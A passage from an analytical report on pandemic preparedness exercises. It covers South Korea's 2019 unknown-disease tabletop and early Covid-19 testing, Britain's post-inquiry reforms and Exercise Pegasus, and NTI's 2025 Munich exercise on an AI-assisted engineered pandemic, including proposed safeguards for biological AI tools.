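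The Japan Times (2022) credits South Korea's overhaul after MERS with giving it an advantage over other countries against Covid-19. As part of this overhaul, lawmakers gave disease investigators wider access to personal records such as phone locations and card payments, and the government created a way to authorise new diagnostic tests in an emergency, before full approval.

In 2018 the KCDC also set up a task force on outbreaks of unknown diseases. It divided these diseases into five groups by their main symptoms (respiratory, haemorrhagic, neurological, rash and diarrhoea) and wrote a laboratory procedure for ruling out known causes in each group. A patient with unexplained pneumonia, for instance, would be tested for more than 30 viruses, bacteria and fungi. If all the tests came back negative, the laboratory would have good reason to suspect something new and would already know what to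 do next.

### The exercise of 17 December

The task force spent about three months preparing a tabletop exercise to test these procedures. In *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) describe it as the first national training on an unknown disease for both outbreak investigators and laboratory specialists. The 22 participants included the head of the KCDC's laboratory centre and the heads of the departments involved.

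In the scenario, a Korean family of four returned from a holiday in mainland China and Hong Kong. Two of them had a dry cough at the airport, and the grandfather had been coughing the evening before, but none had a fever, so the thermal cameras missed them. The father went to work the next day, met ten colleagues and had dinner with friends. Within four days of landing, he and the grandfather were dead and the mother was in intensive care. A nurse, three colleagues and two friends then fell ill.

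The players traced contacts through interviews, medical files, security cameras, card payments and location data. Meanwhile, the laboratory ruled out one known disease after another. It then grew the virus, read its genetic sequence and found a 97.1% match with a known coronavirus. In the scenario, identifying the cause took from 17 to 29 December.

The participants thought a pan-coronavirus PCR test would probably make this faster. A PCR test detects a chosen stretch of genetic material, and most look for a stretch specific to one virus. A pan-coronavirus test looks for a stretch that the whole family shares, so it can detect a new coronavirus, which sequencing then identifies. The exercise convinced the agency that it needed such a test, according to Kim, Kang and colleagues in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*.

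Both papers by the agency's staff date its procedure for finding an unknown pathogen to 2018, although Reuters credited the exercise with the whole procedure. The exercise tested the procedure and led the agency to add the pan-coronavirus test.

### From the exercise to the first patient

Events then followed the scenario closely. These dates come from Kim, Kang and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
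| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission announces an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia. |
| 3 January 2020 | The Korean task force decides to use its procedure on suspected cases and prepares a pan-coronavirus test to go with it. |
| 7–8 January | The first suspected patient tests negative for everything. |
| 12–13 January | China releases the virus's genome, and WHO's website shares a method for testing specifically for it. |
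| 19–20 January | A traveller from Wuhan tests positive on the pan-coronavirus test at Incheon airport's quarantine station. Sequencing confirms South Korea's first case. |
| 22–24 January | All 18 regional public laboratories start using the pan-coronavirus test. |
| 31 January | Those laboratories and the airport station can all use a specific test. |
| 9 March | 118 institutions, 95 of them hospitals, can run about 20,000 tests a day. |

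The pan-coronavirus test was used mainly in January. After that, laboratories relied on the specific test, which the agency had adapted from the method on WHO's website. To reach 20,000 tests a day, South Korea also needed commercial kits, emergency authorisations and quality checks on each new laboratory. On 27 January, a week after the first confirmed case, officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station (Hwang, 2020, *Ten decisive scenes in the COVID-19 epidemic of South Korea*). The exercise deserves some credit for the quick start, but much less for the mass testing that followed.

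It is hard to tell how much time the exercise saved. WHO's website had the specific method six days before the traveller's sample arrived, so South Korea might have confirmed its first case at about the same time without it. But without the exercise, the country would have had no way to look for an unfamiliar coronavirus in early January, and its regional laboratories would probably have started testing about a week later. Lee said the exercise saved a lot of time, and both papers call it valuable, but Lee helped lead it, agency staff wrote the papers, and none of these sources gives a number of days.

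A test for coronaviruses would not detect a designed pathogen from another family. South Korea would then have to fall back on the 2018 procedure and on sequencing, which took 12 days in the scenario. Another exercise could usefully aim to shorten those 12 days.

### Comparing the two exercises

| | Crimson Contagion | South Korean exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 300 organisations over four days, after seven months of smaller events | 22 people |
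| State of the outbreak | Day 47, with the virus known and spreading across the country | A few patients with an unknown disease |
| Who could act on the findings | Congress, the White House, HHS, FEMA, the CDC and the states, depending on the problem | Mainly the task force that ran the exercise |
| Main result | A report on laws, funding, supplies and communication | A decision to develop one test |
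| Time to use | Final report about five months later, with little sign of action before Covid-19 | 17 days until the agency prepared the test for suspected cases, and 34 until it helped confirm one |

The difference in speed probably had more to do with who could fix the problems than with the size of the exercises. The Korean task force found a gap in its own work and had the staff to fill it. HHS could not close most of the gaps it found, because it had no power to amend the Stafford Act or appropriate $10 billion for itself. A country still needs both kinds of exercise, since 22 laboratory specialists and investigators would never have discovered that two departments were sending the president's advisers different briefings.

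South Korea's early response looked good by the end of March 2020. Reuters reported 158 deaths and about 100 or fewer new cases a day for three weeks, after a large early outbreak. Reuters wrote that the December exercise had played a key role, but the exercise was itself a product of the reforms after MERS, so it may have been as much a sign of South Korea's readiness as a cause of it. With those laws and laboratories, and its memory of MERS, the country would probably have moved fast in January 2020 even if the 22 specialists had never met.

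Lee called the match between scenario and reality "blind luck", though The Japan Times rightly notes that while the timing was a fluke, the choice of subject came from experience with MERS. If the next pandemic had been influenza, the pan-coronavirus test would have been useless, and people might now praise Crimson Contagion for its foresight. Crimson Contagion's findings about masks and money applied to either disease. Exercises that resemble a later disaster become famous, while the rest are mostly forgotten, so comparing two famous ones is a poor guide to how well exercises work in general.

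The two exercises tested different things. Crimson Contagion skipped the weeks in which a country has to recognise a new disease and start testing for it, so the slow start of American testing is not evidence that small exercises work better than large ones. The countries also differed in size, in how they divided power between national and local government, and in their recent experience of a dangerous coronavirus. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of an exercise from these differences. Studies across many countries have a better chance of doing so, though they rely on much cruder measures of what each exercise involved.

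## British reforms after Covid-19: scheduled exercises, published findings and outside red teams

After the exercises of 2016 and 2019, officials in Britain and the United States wrote down most of what had gone wrong, but often nobody had a clear duty to fix it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry tried to change that for Britain in its first report, in July 2024. Its *Inquiry Recommendations* lists ten recommendations from that report, and numbers 6, 7 and 9 would together create a system of regular testing. The government agreed with their aims, but loosened the deadlines and did not settle who would sit on its red teams. In autumn 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. A year later it did not appear to have published the full findings.

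### What the inquiry asked for

Under recommendation 6, the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. It would simulate a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves over a number of years, involve national and local bodies, and consider how to help vulnerable people. Covering all these stages matters because Exercise Alice had stopped at 50 cases and Cygnus had started near the peak, so ministers never practised the decisions in between. The fixed interval addresses turnover among ministers and officials. Winter Willow, Cygnus and Pegasus were held about nine years apart, long enough for almost every minister and many senior officials to have moved on.

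Recommendation 7 covers all civil emergency exercises, with an exception for national security. Each of the UK's four governments would publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, stating which body will take each step. They would keep their reports, action plans and emergency plans in one online archive, open to everyone involved in preparing for emergencies. If these rules had applied in 2016, councils would have heard of Exercise Alice before 2022, and each of its 12 actions would have been assigned to a specific body. A department could still miss the deadlines in its published plan, but councils, care homes and members of Parliament would know what to ask about.

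Recommendation 9 is aimed at groupthink, which Hallett blamed for the shared belief that Britain was well prepared. Each government would bring in red teams from outside government and the Civil Service to challenge the principles, evidence, policies and advice behind its emergency planning. An exercise alone can't do this, because it tests only what its designers thought to include.

### What the government accepted

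In January 2025, the UK Government (2025) replied that it "broadly" agreed with the recommendations, but the details of its reply were weaker than the inquiry had wanted.

| Subject | What the inquiry wanted | What the government promised |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | A pandemic exercise in 2025, within a programme of yearly national exercises on various risks |
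| Publication | A report within three months and an action plan within six, for all civil emergency exercises | Published findings from the largest national exercises, which might take up to 12 months |
| Red teams | Teams from outside government and the Civil Service | More use of red teams, with no promise that their members would come from outside |

The government objected to a fixed three-year cycle because pandemic exercises have to share the calendar with exercises for other national emergencies, such as a nationwide power failure. It plans one exercise a year at the highest level, Tier 1, involving ministers or senior officials, the devolved governments and local responders. A pandemic exercise every three years would take up a third of these. That is a fair argument for some flexibility, but without a maximum interval, officials can keep postponing the next pandemic exercise, with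 a good reason each year, without ever deciding to abandon it.

The Cabinet Office's July 2025 update, *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response*, extended the yearly programme to 2030 and again set no interval for pandemic exercises. To meet the inquiry's standard, Britain would need another pandemic exercise by autumn 2028. It would have to compete for a place in the programme with a national exercise on home defence, which the government says it also intends to hold. The government points out that smaller exercises can test pandemic plans in the meantime. These are worth holding, but they are unlikely to put ministers from all four governments under pressure at the same time.

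Official guidance already recommended circulating a report within three months and agreeing an action plan within six. But officials can circulate a report without publishing it, as they did with Cygnus. The government said that debriefing, evaluation and review might delay the public version of a Tier 1 report for up to 12 months, and it set no deadline for publishing an action plan. Four governments and thousands of participants need time to agree on a long report, but they could publish a short list of the most serious problems much sooner. In July 2025, the Cabinet Office was still testing possible solutions for the online archive.

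*Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, in the trade magazine Civil Service World, called ministers "non-committal" about external red teams. The government had agreed that red teams were effective but listed mostly internal ones, including a Ministry of Defence team that brings together red-teamers from across government. It promised to strengthen this central capability and to make clearer when departments should use it.

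### Exercise Pegasus

The health department led Exercise Pegasus, and the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which replaced Public Health England, delivered it. Local resilience forums took part in a preparatory tabletop exercise called Solaris. Feedback from 17 of them mentioned inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*, and the organisers planned to use this feedback in designing the Pegasus scenario.

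The main source on the exercise itself is a ministerial statement, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). The imaginary disease was a new enterovirus that began on a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. Participants faced the outbreak on three main days:

- **18 September 2025:** emergence, when the disease first appears
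- **9 October:** containment, when officials try to stop it from spreading
- **30 October:** mitigation, when they try to limit the harm from an epidemic they can no longer stop

Live participation ended on 5 November. Ministers planned a fourth phase, about recovery, for the summer of 2026.

This was a better subject than the one chosen in 2016. The virus was neither an influenza virus nor a coronavirus, so officials could not simply reuse a plan for either, and the middle phase tested a stage of an outbreak between those covered by Alice and Cygnus. But the statement omits how fast the virus spread, how many people it killed and whether ministers had to consider a lockdown. Until the government publishes these details, outsiders can't judge how hard the test was.

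Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments, local resilience forums, other public bodies, businesses and academics. Baroness Anderson, a government whip, answered questions about the exercise in the House of Lords on 15 January 2026, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026) records. She said that each phase had mobilised 6,000 professionals, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*. That is more than six times the number in Cygnus. The organisers also ran 16 focus groups and four population surveys, involving 2,000 members of the public. This was a clear improvement on Cygnus, in which participants had guessed how the public would react, although people may not behave in a real outbreak as they say they would in a survey.

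Scotland's local partnerships took part in the exercise at two levels. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), a progress update from January, reports that Shetland took part at the more demanding level, responding to scripted events about a pandemic in a remote island community. The exercise also tested a new tool for estimating how many people an emergency would affect unusually severely, which partly meets the inquiry's request about vulnerable people.

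One peer told Anderson that a real pandemic is relentless and exhausting, whereas Pegasus took place on separate days. She replied that the organisers had used focus groups and other methods to make it as realistic as possible, and that it was partly meant to make sure people knew each other. This did not really answer the point, because participants could use the three weeks between the main days to rest, reread the plan and catch up on their normal work. But nobody could take 6,000 professionals away from their jobs for three months. A more practical way to test fatigue would be to have one local forum and one department play continuously for a week, with night shifts and staff off sick.

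Another peer, a vice-president of the Local Government Association, said that local forums were clearer about their roles after Pegasus but could not afford to keep the staff they had trained for it. Anderson mentioned £460 million for health preparedness and an existing scheme to strengthen local forums, but did not promise the multi-year funding the peer had asked for.

It is unclear who evaluated Pegasus. Anderson said that evaluation was under way but did not name an evaluator, and the Scottish Government began its own review. If the health department and UKHSA are also judging the results, they are assessing plans for which they are largely responsible. In January 2025 the government said that Pegasus would include a red team component, but in its later statements to Parliament about the exercise it did not identify the team or describe its findings.

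### What the government has published

If the deadlines are counted from 5 November 2025, when live participation ended, the inquiry's timetable required a report by early February 2026 and an action plan by early May. The government's own 12-month limit expired in early November 2026.

The government missed the first deadline. In March it said a full report would follow in winter 2026, and the UK Government (2026) repeated that aim in its July progress report on national resilience. No full report or separate action plan appeared to be public by late 2026. Even if the report came out on 1 December, the start of winter, it would appear almost 13 months after live participation ended.

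The government could reply that Pegasus did not end until the recovery phase, so the time limit for reporting would start in the summer of 2026 at the earliest. That is reasonable for the final report but a poor reason to hold back findings about the first three phases, because a hospital or council that could not cope in October 2025 might face a real outbreak before the discussions about recovery are finished.

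Some of the early findings influenced policy. On 25 March 2026 the government released a new pandemic strategy to replace the influenza strategy of 2011, having planned to release it in autumn 2025. The UK Government's press release, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, says that Pegasus directly informed the strategy. UKHSA will build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing. Officials will also prepare options for measures to protect communities and draft a bill that can apply to many kinds of pathogen. The bill extends work government lawyers did after Cygnus.

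These measures are sensible, and some address gaps that Alice revealed ten years earlier. But the release doesn't separate what officials learned from Pegasus from what they had already decided to do after Covid-19. Britain would probably have wanted better testing services even without an exercise. A report listing which plans failed on which day, with an action plan addressing each failure, would show how much Pegasus contributed.

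The guide to the official tracking website, UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025), defines a "closed" recommendation as one that is fully implemented, with the required actions completed. Recommendation 6 calls for an exercise every three years, but by July 2026 the Scottish Government had sent the inquiry a close-out report on it after a single exercise. Scotland had taken part in everything it was asked to join, but one exercise cannot complete a recurring duty. It would be safer to leave such a recommendation open and list the date of the next exercise beside it.

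### Red teams since the inquiry

The government has done more red-teaming since its reply, mainly through the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal check on whether Britain could cope with its reasonable worst-case scenarios. According to its July 2026 progress report, the government set up a dedicated function to red-team the assessment for the first time. The Government Office for Science supported it, and sessions covered all 23 response capabilities in the assessment. The government says it is addressing the "systemic findings", but doesn't list them or say whether any red-teamers came from outside government.

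The Government Office for Science was also due to have a broader red team ready by autumn 2026. The Cabinet Office and the lead department for each risk could call on it "on a case by case basis". The government has also trained civil servants to challenge assumptions and recognise groupthink. By January 2025, more than 680 had taken the course in six months. This training may well improve meetings, but officials who have taken it must still decide whether to contradict their own directors.

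The most independent scrutiny comes from expert panels, though the government doesn't call them red teams. Hallett had also recommended a permanent independent body, established by law, to assess the country's readiness. Ministers decided that a new statutory body was unnecessary and offered the panels instead, each with a chair from outside government. A panel would study the plans for one major risk, interview the officials responsible and make recommendations. The government would publish the recommendations and describe what it had done in response, leaving out classified material.

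According to the July 2025 update, the panels were to start work in April 2026. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025. The UK Resilience Academy helps to run the scheme, and in April 2026 an MP asked which plans it had scrutinised over the past year. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, mentioned the pilot in his reply but named no plan (Parallel Parliament, *UK Resilience Academy*, 2026). That July, the government was still saying it would launch the full programme.

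Scotland has tried another kind of outside challenge. The Scottish Government reports that academics, officials, emergency practitioners and people with personal experience met in workshops on subjects such as misinformation and the needs of disabled people. These groups may notice problems that officials overlook, but unlike a red team, they were not trying to find the weaknesses in a particular pandemic plan.

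### Should red teams come from inside or outside?

An internal red team can see secret material. Britain's main risk assessment is classified, and the Cabinet Office keeps its operational plans for catastrophic risks internal. An outsider who can read only the public versions may criticise a weakness that officials have already fixed, or praise a plan that doesn't work.

Officials may also speak more openly to an internal red team than to outsiders who might talk to the press. Internal teams know which office really makes a decision, even when the organisation chart shows a different one. They will still be there two years later to check whether anyone acted on their advice.

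Members of an internal red team have the same employer as the people they challenge, and often the same training and beliefs. A civil servant who tells her department that its whole strategy is built around the wrong disease risks much more than a visiting professor who says the same. This argument is especially strong in Britain because of the groupthink there before Covid-19.

Security vetting can solve much of the access problem. The government already asks independent experts to review risks in its classified assessment, so it must have ways to show them at least some secret material. Vetting also suits a biological red team because a list of the country's weaknesses would be useful to an attacker. Trust is harder to arrange, but it would help if outsiders served a fixed term of a year or two, long enough to get to know the officials but too short to come to depend on them for promotion.

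The questions a red team examines may matter as much as who is on it. If departments decide when to call in the red team, those with the weakest plans have the least reason to do so. Using an outside team would not solve this problem if the department wrote its instructions. A red team therefore needs the power to choose at least some of its subjects and to report directly to the ministers' committee on resilience.

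On balance, the inquiry was right to ask for outsiders, but they would work better with a few insiders to help them find the right documents and people. The expert panels could include both. Some weaknesses appear only under pressure, so reading plans and interviewing officials won't reveal everything. A panel could also test the plans by writing several of the injects for the next national exercise and keeping them from the departments taking part.

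### Engineered and AI-enabled threats

British policy formally covers deliberate outbreaks, because the 2023 Biological Security Strategy applies to significant biological risks however they occur. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy*, the first report on the strategy's implementation, lists regular exercises against biological threats among the strategy's aims and makes the Cabinet Office responsible for them. In July 2026 the government reported progress on all 15 of the strategy's intended outcomes.

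However, neither the public descriptions of Pegasus nor the government's disclosures about red-teaming its capabilities assessment mention an attacker, an engineered virus or an AI system. The government's July 2026 resilience report does discuss AI, but as a risk to the economy, jobs and public trust, with deepfakes as the main example.

Secret work may go further. The Cabinet Office told the inquiry that it organises red-teaming on emerging threats but did not name them. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen would be an obvious candidate. Officials have also been assessing whether local forums could respond to chemical, biological and radiological incidents. Neither fact shows that anyone has rehearsed an AI-enabled attack. If anyone has, the government could say so without revealing the scenario.

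The health department says that lessons from Pegasus will apply to a range of diseases and transmission routes. This is probably true of lessons about hospital beds, testing and public messages, which a country needs whatever caused the outbreak. The lessons are less likely to help with a criminal investigation or a request for an AI company's records, because the outbreak in Pegasus began naturally on a distant island and gave participants no reason to practise either.

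Officials could fill this gap before the next large exercise by replaying the first two phases of Pegasus as a one-day tabletop exercise with a smaller group. They could reuse the existing timetable and imaginary virus, and add the suspicious chatbot account and the disputed origin from the Norvia example. Comparing the two sets of decisions would give some idea of how suspicion of an attack changes the response, such as whether ministers wait longer before acting or stop sharing information with the laboratories. The comparison would be rough, since people who played in 2025 would remember the virus, but the organisers could invite people who had not taken part.

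## The 2025 Munich exercise on an AI-engineered virus

At a tabletop exercise in Munich in February 2025, fourteen senior people discussed a pandemic that an extremist group had started with the help of AI tools. The public descriptions of Exercise Pegasus mention neither an attacker nor an AI system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, announced the Munich exercise as an official side event of the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political and military leaders. NTI (2025) gives the date as 13 February. The players did not run a response to the outbreak. They focused mainly on prevention, and finished by recommending ways to keep such tools away from similar groups in future.

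NTI and the conference had held four earlier exercises, starting in 2019. In the fourth, 19 leaders met online to discuss a scenario in which an engineered virus was used to attack cattle and spread to people. The scenario ended with 2.2 billion cases and more than 120 million deaths, according to NTI (2022). The series may have paused since 2025, because NTI (2026) describes a roundtable on the Biological Weapons Convention at the next Munich conference but no tabletop exercise.

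### Three moves

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise for NTI. The outbreak begins in an invented country, Ankovia. The attackers, a group called KILL-9, have money and trained scientists, and have posed as a biotechnology start-up to get equipment and materials. They expect to survive the pandemic on a well-stocked rural compound. The designers chose a small, skilled team rather than an amateur with a chatbot, which fits the evidence on what AI adds to attackers' abilities.

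| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths | Deaths per recorded case | Situation | Questions for the players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | 1.5% | Thirteen countries have cases. Investigators suspect a deliberate release. | What are biological design tools, and which safeguards do they lack? |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | 2.7% | WHO has declared a pandemic emergency. Investigators have identified KILL-9 and confirmed that it used AI tools. | What risks and benefits are peculiar to these tools, and how do they change what states and other groups can do? |
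| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | 7.0% | Distribution of a vaccine begins, and an international commission investigates the origin. | What should the world do to prevent a repeat? |

Cases grew about 6.6-fold in the 28 days between the first two moves, doubling roughly every ten days. Over the following year they doubled only every 33 days on average, mostly because the epidemic model, which the consultancy Deloitte developed, assumes that masks, distancing and similar measures reduce transmission by 40% everywhere from day 30, around the time of the second move. Each patient infects 2.4 others without these measures and 1.44 with them, so the outbreak keeps growing. A reduction of more than 58% would have made it shrink, but the designers had fixed the figure at 40%. The 60 million deaths were therefore written into the scenario in advance, as were the million in Dark Winter.

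Deaths per case rise for two reasons. Deaths come later than infections, so while cases are doubling every ten days, most recorded patients have only recently fallen ill. Hospitals also run out of ventilators. In the model, one patient in ten needs a ventilator, and those who don't get one die. About 1.5% of all patients would die if everyone who sought treatment got a ventilator, compared with 10% if there were none. The model has about 658,000 ventilators worldwide, and each patient uses one for 28 days, so at most 9.4 million of the roughly 86 million people who needed a ventilator could have had one in 400 days.

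A health minister who took July's 1.5% as the true fatality rate would have planned for far too few deaths. An exercise about the response could usefully test whether participants make this mistake. Participants in Munich did not have to decide who got a ventilator. They also did not have to act while the virus's origin was in dispute, because investigators in the scenario had named the attackers within four weeks.

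### Six safeguards

In the third move, the players acted as the commission of inquiry. They judged six kinds of safeguard on effectiveness, feasibility and the risk of holding back useful science, and recommended whether to adopt, reject or further explore each one. Severance and colleagues give no vote counts or numerical scores, so the ratings below are their summaries of the discussion.

| Safeguard | How the players judged it |
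|---|---|
| Managed access: checks on who may use the most powerful design tools | The most promising option. Moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if done properly |
| Incentives, such as grants or tax breaks for good practice | Supported, especially at national level, where governments have more control over research institutions |
| Built-in screening: the tool checks its own designs for signs of danger | Medium to high effectiveness but only medium feasibility, because the technology is immature |
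| Norms, such as codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but of doubtful use against a determined attacker |
| Punishments, such as prosecutions or sanctions | Sharp disagreement, with doubts that countries could agree on enforcement |
| Controls on the data used to train the tools | Low feasibility and possible harm to research. Most would reject them or explore them only in very limited cases |

The players considered fairly practical incentives, such as a funding agency refusing grants to laboratories that ignore biosecurity norms, which would matter to most academic scientists. One player said that current screening tools "aren't very good". Several thought codes of conduct could become "security theater", visible measures that make people feel safer without making them safer.

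The low rating for data controls is hard to interpret because the players seem to have rejected a broader proposal than the one on the list. NTI's option covered unpublished data and data that laboratories had yet to generate. The players said little about either and mainly objected that huge amounts of biological data are already public.

A year later, that option had gained support. In the journal *Science* in February 2026, more than 100 researchers endorsed limits on a narrow band of new pathogen data, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). Yassif, who co-wrote the NTI report, also argued for managing access to future data. She agreed with the players that removing existing data from the internet would be futile, but that objection doesn't apply to future data, and she pointed out that most of the data needed to train future models does not exist yet.

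The players may have been right to prefer managed access, but it had an advantage because NTI, which drew up their list of options, had already adopted it as policy. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), published three months before the exercise, proposed a platform open only to legitimate users. An earlier paper, *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), also lists access management among its measures.

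The list also left out screening of DNA synthesis orders. In discussion, the players called the step from a digital design to physical material a crucial point for security, but all six options concerned AI tools or the people who use and develop them. Managed access came first only among those six, so the exercise can't show whether a government with a limited budget should spend it on managed access or on better screening.

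### How managed access would work

After the exercise, Carter and Butchello (2026) developed the idea of managed access for NTI in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, drawing on a workshop and interviews with developers, funders and other experts. In their framework, the controls on access depend on how dangerous a tool is and how much of it a user receives.

A user who downloads a model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), can run it in private, alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people send requests through an application programming interface (API), the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. API access therefore requires lighter checks than a download does.

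| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

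An "identifiable, legitimate" user has a working email address or phone number and belongs to an institution or group with a proper interest in the subject. To establish the user's reason for using the tool, the developer might also phone them, check a government ID and confirm that they are active in science. For a specific project, it would check funding and institutional oversight, or ask someone else at the institution. Even these checks are lighter than those DNA sellers often apply to their riskiest orders, because a design tool supplies no physical material.

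Some companies already work this way, though partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind offers anyone API access to a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. The Irish Times (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users who want the advanced capabilities of their general-purpose chatbots.

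Small developers would find it harder to control access. An academic team may have no money to host a model and nobody to vet applicants after the student who built it leaves. Many journals and funders also require scientists to publish their tools openly. Carter and Butchello propose a shared platform, which could also help people who lack the computers or skills to run a model. But a platform run by an American government laboratory might put off foreign scientists, and one interviewee said that some researchers would hesitate to identify themselves in case their subject made them a target for funding cuts. Checks on affiliation also tend to favour rich, established universities over new or poor institutions, particularly in the global south.

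Most of these checks establish that a user belongs to a real organisation with a scientific purpose. The larger difficulty is that KILL-9, the attacker in NTI's own scenario, had created a company that looked like such an organisation and employed real scientists. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a separate proposal, would rely even more on institutions, because universities and companies already vet the people they hire. That is sensible against a rogue employee, but much less so against an attacker who has set up the institution as a cover.

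RAND (2026) draws a similar distinction. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with few resources, but a well-funded group is harder to stop and may have to be deterred by the risk of being caught. Managed access can still help against such a group if the developer monitors users after admitting them, though Carter and Butchello call many of the monitoring methods underdeveloped. The players rated managed access as moderately to highly effective, but Severance and colleagues don't describe anyone asking whether it would have stopped KILL-9. NTI could test this fairly cheaply by having a red team pose as a start-up and apply for access to a mock platform with no dangerous tools.

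### Barriers and institutions

The players agreed that AI was lowering the scientific barriers to biological weapons, but disagreed about how much this mattered. Some expected that people would soon be able to describe a goal to a chatbot, which would direct design tools and robotic laboratories with little human help. Others replied that an attacker would still need restricted materials, equipment and practical skill. Most thought that only technically sophisticated groups could carry out an attack like KILL-9's at the time. They based this judgment on their own experience in early 2025, and the exercise gave them no new evidence about it.

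The players also discussed whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. One suggested that the answer depends on the attacker. Terrorists gain expertise they lack, while a state that wanted biological weapons probably has the experts already and gains more from faster vaccines and better disease surveillance. If so, the number of possible attackers could grow even as the best-prepared countries become safer. Countries without good laboratories and vaccine factories would face more possible attackers without the benefit of better defences.

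No player wanted to wait and see. They thought the Biological Weapons Convention and WHO lacked the technical expertise and speed to deal with AI, but they had little interest in a new treaty or agency. They preferred to improve existing arrangements, let developers lead on standards, and borrow ideas from banking and cybersecurity, where rules have to change quickly. One player cited the tracking of cryptocurrency payments as an example.

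This reluctance is understandable, since a treaty could take years to negotiate and be out of date by the time it took effect. But the players also wanted an official international forum to discuss which AI capabilities should trigger immediate intervention. Someone would have to carry out that intervention, and a forum without legal powers could only ask for cooperation. The exercise would have tested this preference better if the commission had faced a company that refused to cooperate.

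### Who the players were

Only one of the 14 was listed with a government post, the colonel who directs the German armed forces' microbiology institute. The rest came mainly from universities, research institutes, companies and non-profit organisations. The lack of government officials matters less here than it would in a test of a government's readiness, because a scientist who knows the tools may be more useful than a minister in discussing which safeguards to develop. But nobody had to say what their own government would pay for or put into law.

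Two players worked for Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA, one of them as its chief executive. According to the report, several participants recommended the DNA industry's voluntary screening as a model for AI developers, and saw reducing legal exposure and influencing future regulation as reasons for companies to act early. The report doesn't name these participants, so they may not have included the two from Twist. People who run such screening know better than most what works, but their companies have an interest in how governments regulate it. The listed participants included no representative of a leading AI laboratory.

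Others had links to the organiser, NTI. One was its former president, and another, Brian Tse, runs Concordia AI, which later partnered with NTI in a working group. This doesn't make their judgements wrong, but their agreement supports NTI's proposals less than agreement among 14 independent participants would.

The report's first finding is that the scenario is plausible. The players' expertise gives their judgment on this some weight, but they were assessing a story that NTI had written for them. An accompanying NTI article, *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, goes further and calls this "a risk that the world isn’t ready for". The exercise didn't test the world's readiness, because no country in it had to detect the outbreak, find hospital beds or distribute a vaccine.

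### The recommendations and what followed

The recommendations are the authors' own and don't necessarily reflect the players' views. They ask for:

- **Research:** governments, industry and philanthropists should pay for work on safeguards, including managed access and screening.
- **Institutes:** more countries should set up AI safety or security institutes with expertise in biology.
- **A global platform:** developers, scientists and officials should use it to agree and spread good practice.
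- **Defence:** governments and scientists should use AI to detect outbreaks, develop vaccines and find people who are planning attacks.

None of these has a deadline, and only the third has a named body to build on, NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum. The clearest follow-up has also come through the forum, where NTI and Concordia AI launched a working group to improve tests of AI models' biological capabilities, with experts from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. Getting Chinese and American specialists to compare methods is an achievement, but the group's aims are modest. NTI (2026) warns in an August overview that none of the evaluations covered there directly measures biological risk.

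Research on safeguards has also continued. Besides the managed access framework, *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposed tamper-evident records of how a user produced a design, which a DNA seller could inspect before filling an order. Berke, Kilian and colleagues think the technology is ready and that the harder problems are who would run the system, how much work it would impose on researchers, and who would read the records. NTI promised a clear set of risk tiers as its next step. In its January 2026 announcement, it said only that it would "explore the possibility" of building a demonstration platform.

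There has been less visible progress on the recommendation about institutes. An international network of institutes already existed before the exercise. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists ten members from the network's launch in November 2024, and AISI (2026) lists the same ten. The network has finished its first guide to good practice in evaluating AI, but it has changed its name from "safety institutes" to "measurement, evaluation and science", which suggests a narrower role than NTI had in mind. The US standards agency NIST announced that it was restarting a task group on chemical and biological security.

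Governments have put the most money into defence. The Hindustan Times reports that Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is part of a £165 million national initiative. The lab's first tasks include early detection of biological threats, according to a government text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers* describes a British competition that offered up to £2 million for projects that included AI for diagnosis and vaccines. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) called for similar American investment.

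These steps match the recommendations, but published accounts don't credit the Munich exercise. AI models improved quickly in 2026, and developers' warnings gave governments a more obvious reason to act. Except for NTI's own projects, most of these steps would probably have happened without the exercise.

### The Munich simulation of 2024

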